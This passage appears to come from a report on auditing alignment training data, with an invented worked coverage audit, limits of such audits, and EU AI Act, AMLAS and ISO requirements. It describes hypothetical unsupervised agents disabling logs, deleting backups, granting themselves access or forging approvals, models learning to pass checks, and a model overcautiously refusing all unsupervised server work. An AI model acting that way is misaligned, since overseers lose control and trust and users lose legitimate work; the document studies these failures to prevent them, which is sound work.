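Ba and colleagues also prove that if the real data contain nothing along a direction, no one can tell from the synthetic data alone whether their labels are systematically wrong. This is a serious problem for tail cases, which often have no real examples. The proof is for a linear model, which is far simpler than a language model, and they tested their method for choosing examples on maths problems with known answers. But the practical lesson seems sound. Before a developer trains on hundreds of model-written responses about unattended hospital agents, people who know hospital systems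 should decide what the agent ought to do in a few dozen cases and check the generated responses against those decisions.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer audits 6,000 prompts using the six dimensions from the earlier example. All the numbers here are invented. The prompts contain 154 of the 166 possible pairs of values, so pairwise coverage is 93%. The table shows the nine cells for oversight and tools, which include two of the 12 missing pairs. The developer tests the current model on 200 new prompts in each cell. Each cell's contribution is its harm weight multiplied by its failure rate.

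| Oversight | Tools | Training prompts | Harm weight | Held-out failure rate | Contribution | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | None | 2,400 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | Leave |
| Approval of every step | Read only | 900 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | Leave |
| Approval of every step | Can change systems | 700 | 10 | 8% | 0.80 | Check the training responses |
| Review afterwards | None | 1,300 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | Leave |
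| Review afterwards | Read only | 400 | 4 | 1.5% | 0.06 | Leave |
| Review afterwards | Can change systems | 6 | 20 | 3% | 0.60 | Read all six prompts, then add more |
| None | None | 294 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | Leave |
| None | Read only | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | Keep empty as a held-out cell |
| None | Can change systems | 0 | 40 | 12% | 4.80 | Write prompts and restrict use |

Seven of the nine cells contain prompts, so coverage for this pair of dimensions is 78%. The two empty cells have half the total weight, so harm-weighted coverage is only 50%. The last cell, which includes the hospital agent, accounts for about 74% of the expected harm.

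The developer should treat the two empty cells differently. Training seems to have carried over to unsupervised agents that can only read files, which failed in two of 200 tests. Even if their true failure rate were 3.6%, about the highest plausible rate given this result, they would contribute only 0.36. Leaving that cell empty saves effort and lets the developer keep using it to test whether training carries over. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that most practical systems can't have complete data, but they expect developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

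The third row, by contrast, has 700 prompts, but the model still fails 8% of the time, so adding more similar prompts would probably do little. In Anthropic's experiments, better responses to similar prompts reduced misbehaviour far more than the original responses had. The developer should therefore check whether the responses in this cell explain the right choice and whether the prompts vary enough.

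Different harm weights could change the order of work. If the last cell's weight were 4 instead of 40, its contribution would be 0.48, below the 0.80 and 0.60 of two other cells. It would still need new prompts, but the other two would come first.

Suppose the developer writes 600 prompts for the last cell. The prompts cover agents that could switch off logs, delete backups or give themselves more access, but the developer deliberately leaves out agents that could forge an approval. After retraining, the model fails 2% of new tests on the included temptations and 9% of tests on forged approvals. The training worked for the cases in the prompts but barely carried over to another case in the same cell. The developer should split the cell by the kind of wrongdoing available and write prompts for more kinds. If the developer adds forged approvals to the next training set, the next audit will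 need a different held-out case.

All nine cells need another test after retraining, because the model may have got worse somewhere else. The new tests should include harmless tasks. A model that refuses to change any server without a person present would pass every test about logging but be useless for the overnight work it was meant to do.

### How the audit can mislead

A few labelling errors can change measured coverage substantially. If the six prompts in the sixth row actually describe agents that need approval for every step, ordinary coverage falls from 78% to 67% and harm-weighted coverage from 50% to 30%. Those six errors would affect only 0.1% of the 6,000 prompts. Besides having someone read the prompts in sparsely filled cells, the developer could require a minimum number, such as 20, before counting a cell as covered.

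For labels that need judgement, discussion may work better than voting. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three eye specialists labelled medical images. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists settled disagreements by adjudication rather than majority vote. The judges in the stress test of model specifications also differed in their interpretations, so a majority vote among models may hide uncertainty about what a label means.

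Developers can also write prompts just to raise the score. In the worked example, two new prompts would raise both coverage figures to 100%, but the model would probably behave as before. A generator could fill a cell by adding "nobody is on duty" to an existing prompt about a harmless task. Requiring 20 prompts per cell would help only a little, because the generator could write 20 versions of one dilemma.

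The best protection against gaps in a training set is to judge it by how often the trained model fails tests that the prompt writers haven't seen. Hawkins and colleagues consider it imperative to hide verification data from the developers, because a model can learn to avoid one known failure without becoming reliable in similar cases. A separate team should write these tests, preferably with a different generator. Hollander argues that a constant supply of new random scenarios makes it harder for a model to learn a shortcut. He acknowledges that this only trains the model to pass the checks, so it works only if the checks capture what people want. The team that designs the checks should therefore look for ways a model could pass them and still cause harm.

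A missing dimension is harder to detect, since it doesn't lower the coverage score. One clue is a cell where the failures have something in common. If 22 of the 24 failures in the last row involved a second AI agent, the developer should probably add a dimension for other agents. Hollander gives coordination between several agents as an example of what a first map might neglect. He also suggests disposable maps, where anyone with a hunch can copy the map, add a dimension, run some tests and discard the copy if they find nothing. Activation features that are common in the failed tests but rare in the successful ones could suggest other dimensions to try.

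New incidents are a more independent check. For each one, the developer can ask whether the current dimensions would have separated it from similar harmless situations. If three of the last 20 incidents needed a new dimension, about 15% of future incidents may need one too, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 38%. This estimate covers only the kinds of incident that people notice and report.

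Some systems may have too many possible dimensions for one map. Hollander notes that an AI chief executive could run a restaurant, a factory or almost any other business, each with its own features and strategies. He suggests separate maps for different kinds of business, or a single map organised by how harm occurs, but thinks the number of dimensions may be the hardest problem for his proposal. A developer can reduce the problem by limiting what the model is allowed to do. For example, an agent allowed only to transfer hospital records needs a much smaller map than one allowed to run the hospital.

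### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for complete training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for high-risk AI systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and "complete in view of the intended purpose". Developers must also identify data gaps that prevent them from complying with the Act and work out how to address them. This is close to what the audit does, but the article sets no coverage measure or minimum percentage.

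These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for technical standards, which the Commission says help companies understand what they have to do.

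Article 10 covers high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model isn't one just because it is powerful. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk product, the article doesn't specify whether the original developer's alignment prompts count as part of the product's training data. The phrase "intended purpose" is also hard to apply to prompts for a model that people can use for almost anything.

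*Annex XI* of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the scope and main characteristics of their training data. For models that pose systemic risk, they must also describe any adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning". A developer could meet these requirements by accurately describing a training set that has no prompts about unattended agents.

AMLAS asks for more detail but is only guidance. It tells developers to consider the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data, and it measures completeness against the dimensions of the environment where the system will operate. In one example, a classifier for 43 types of road sign has to work at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A check might show that the data include no 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain early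 in the morning. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning for a defined task, though it says its advice on data may also help with reinforcement learning. A developer could apply the method to alignment prompts, but would first have to define the environment.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the international standard for automated driving, covers harm caused by an inadequate specification or by a system that performs poorly even though no part has broken down. It separates known scenarios from unknown ones and has a section on estimating the remaining risk from unidentified hazardous scenarios. Alignment audits need a similar section because a coverage table contains only known dimensions. But the standard applies only to road vehicles, and ISO kept that scope when it began revising it in July 2026.
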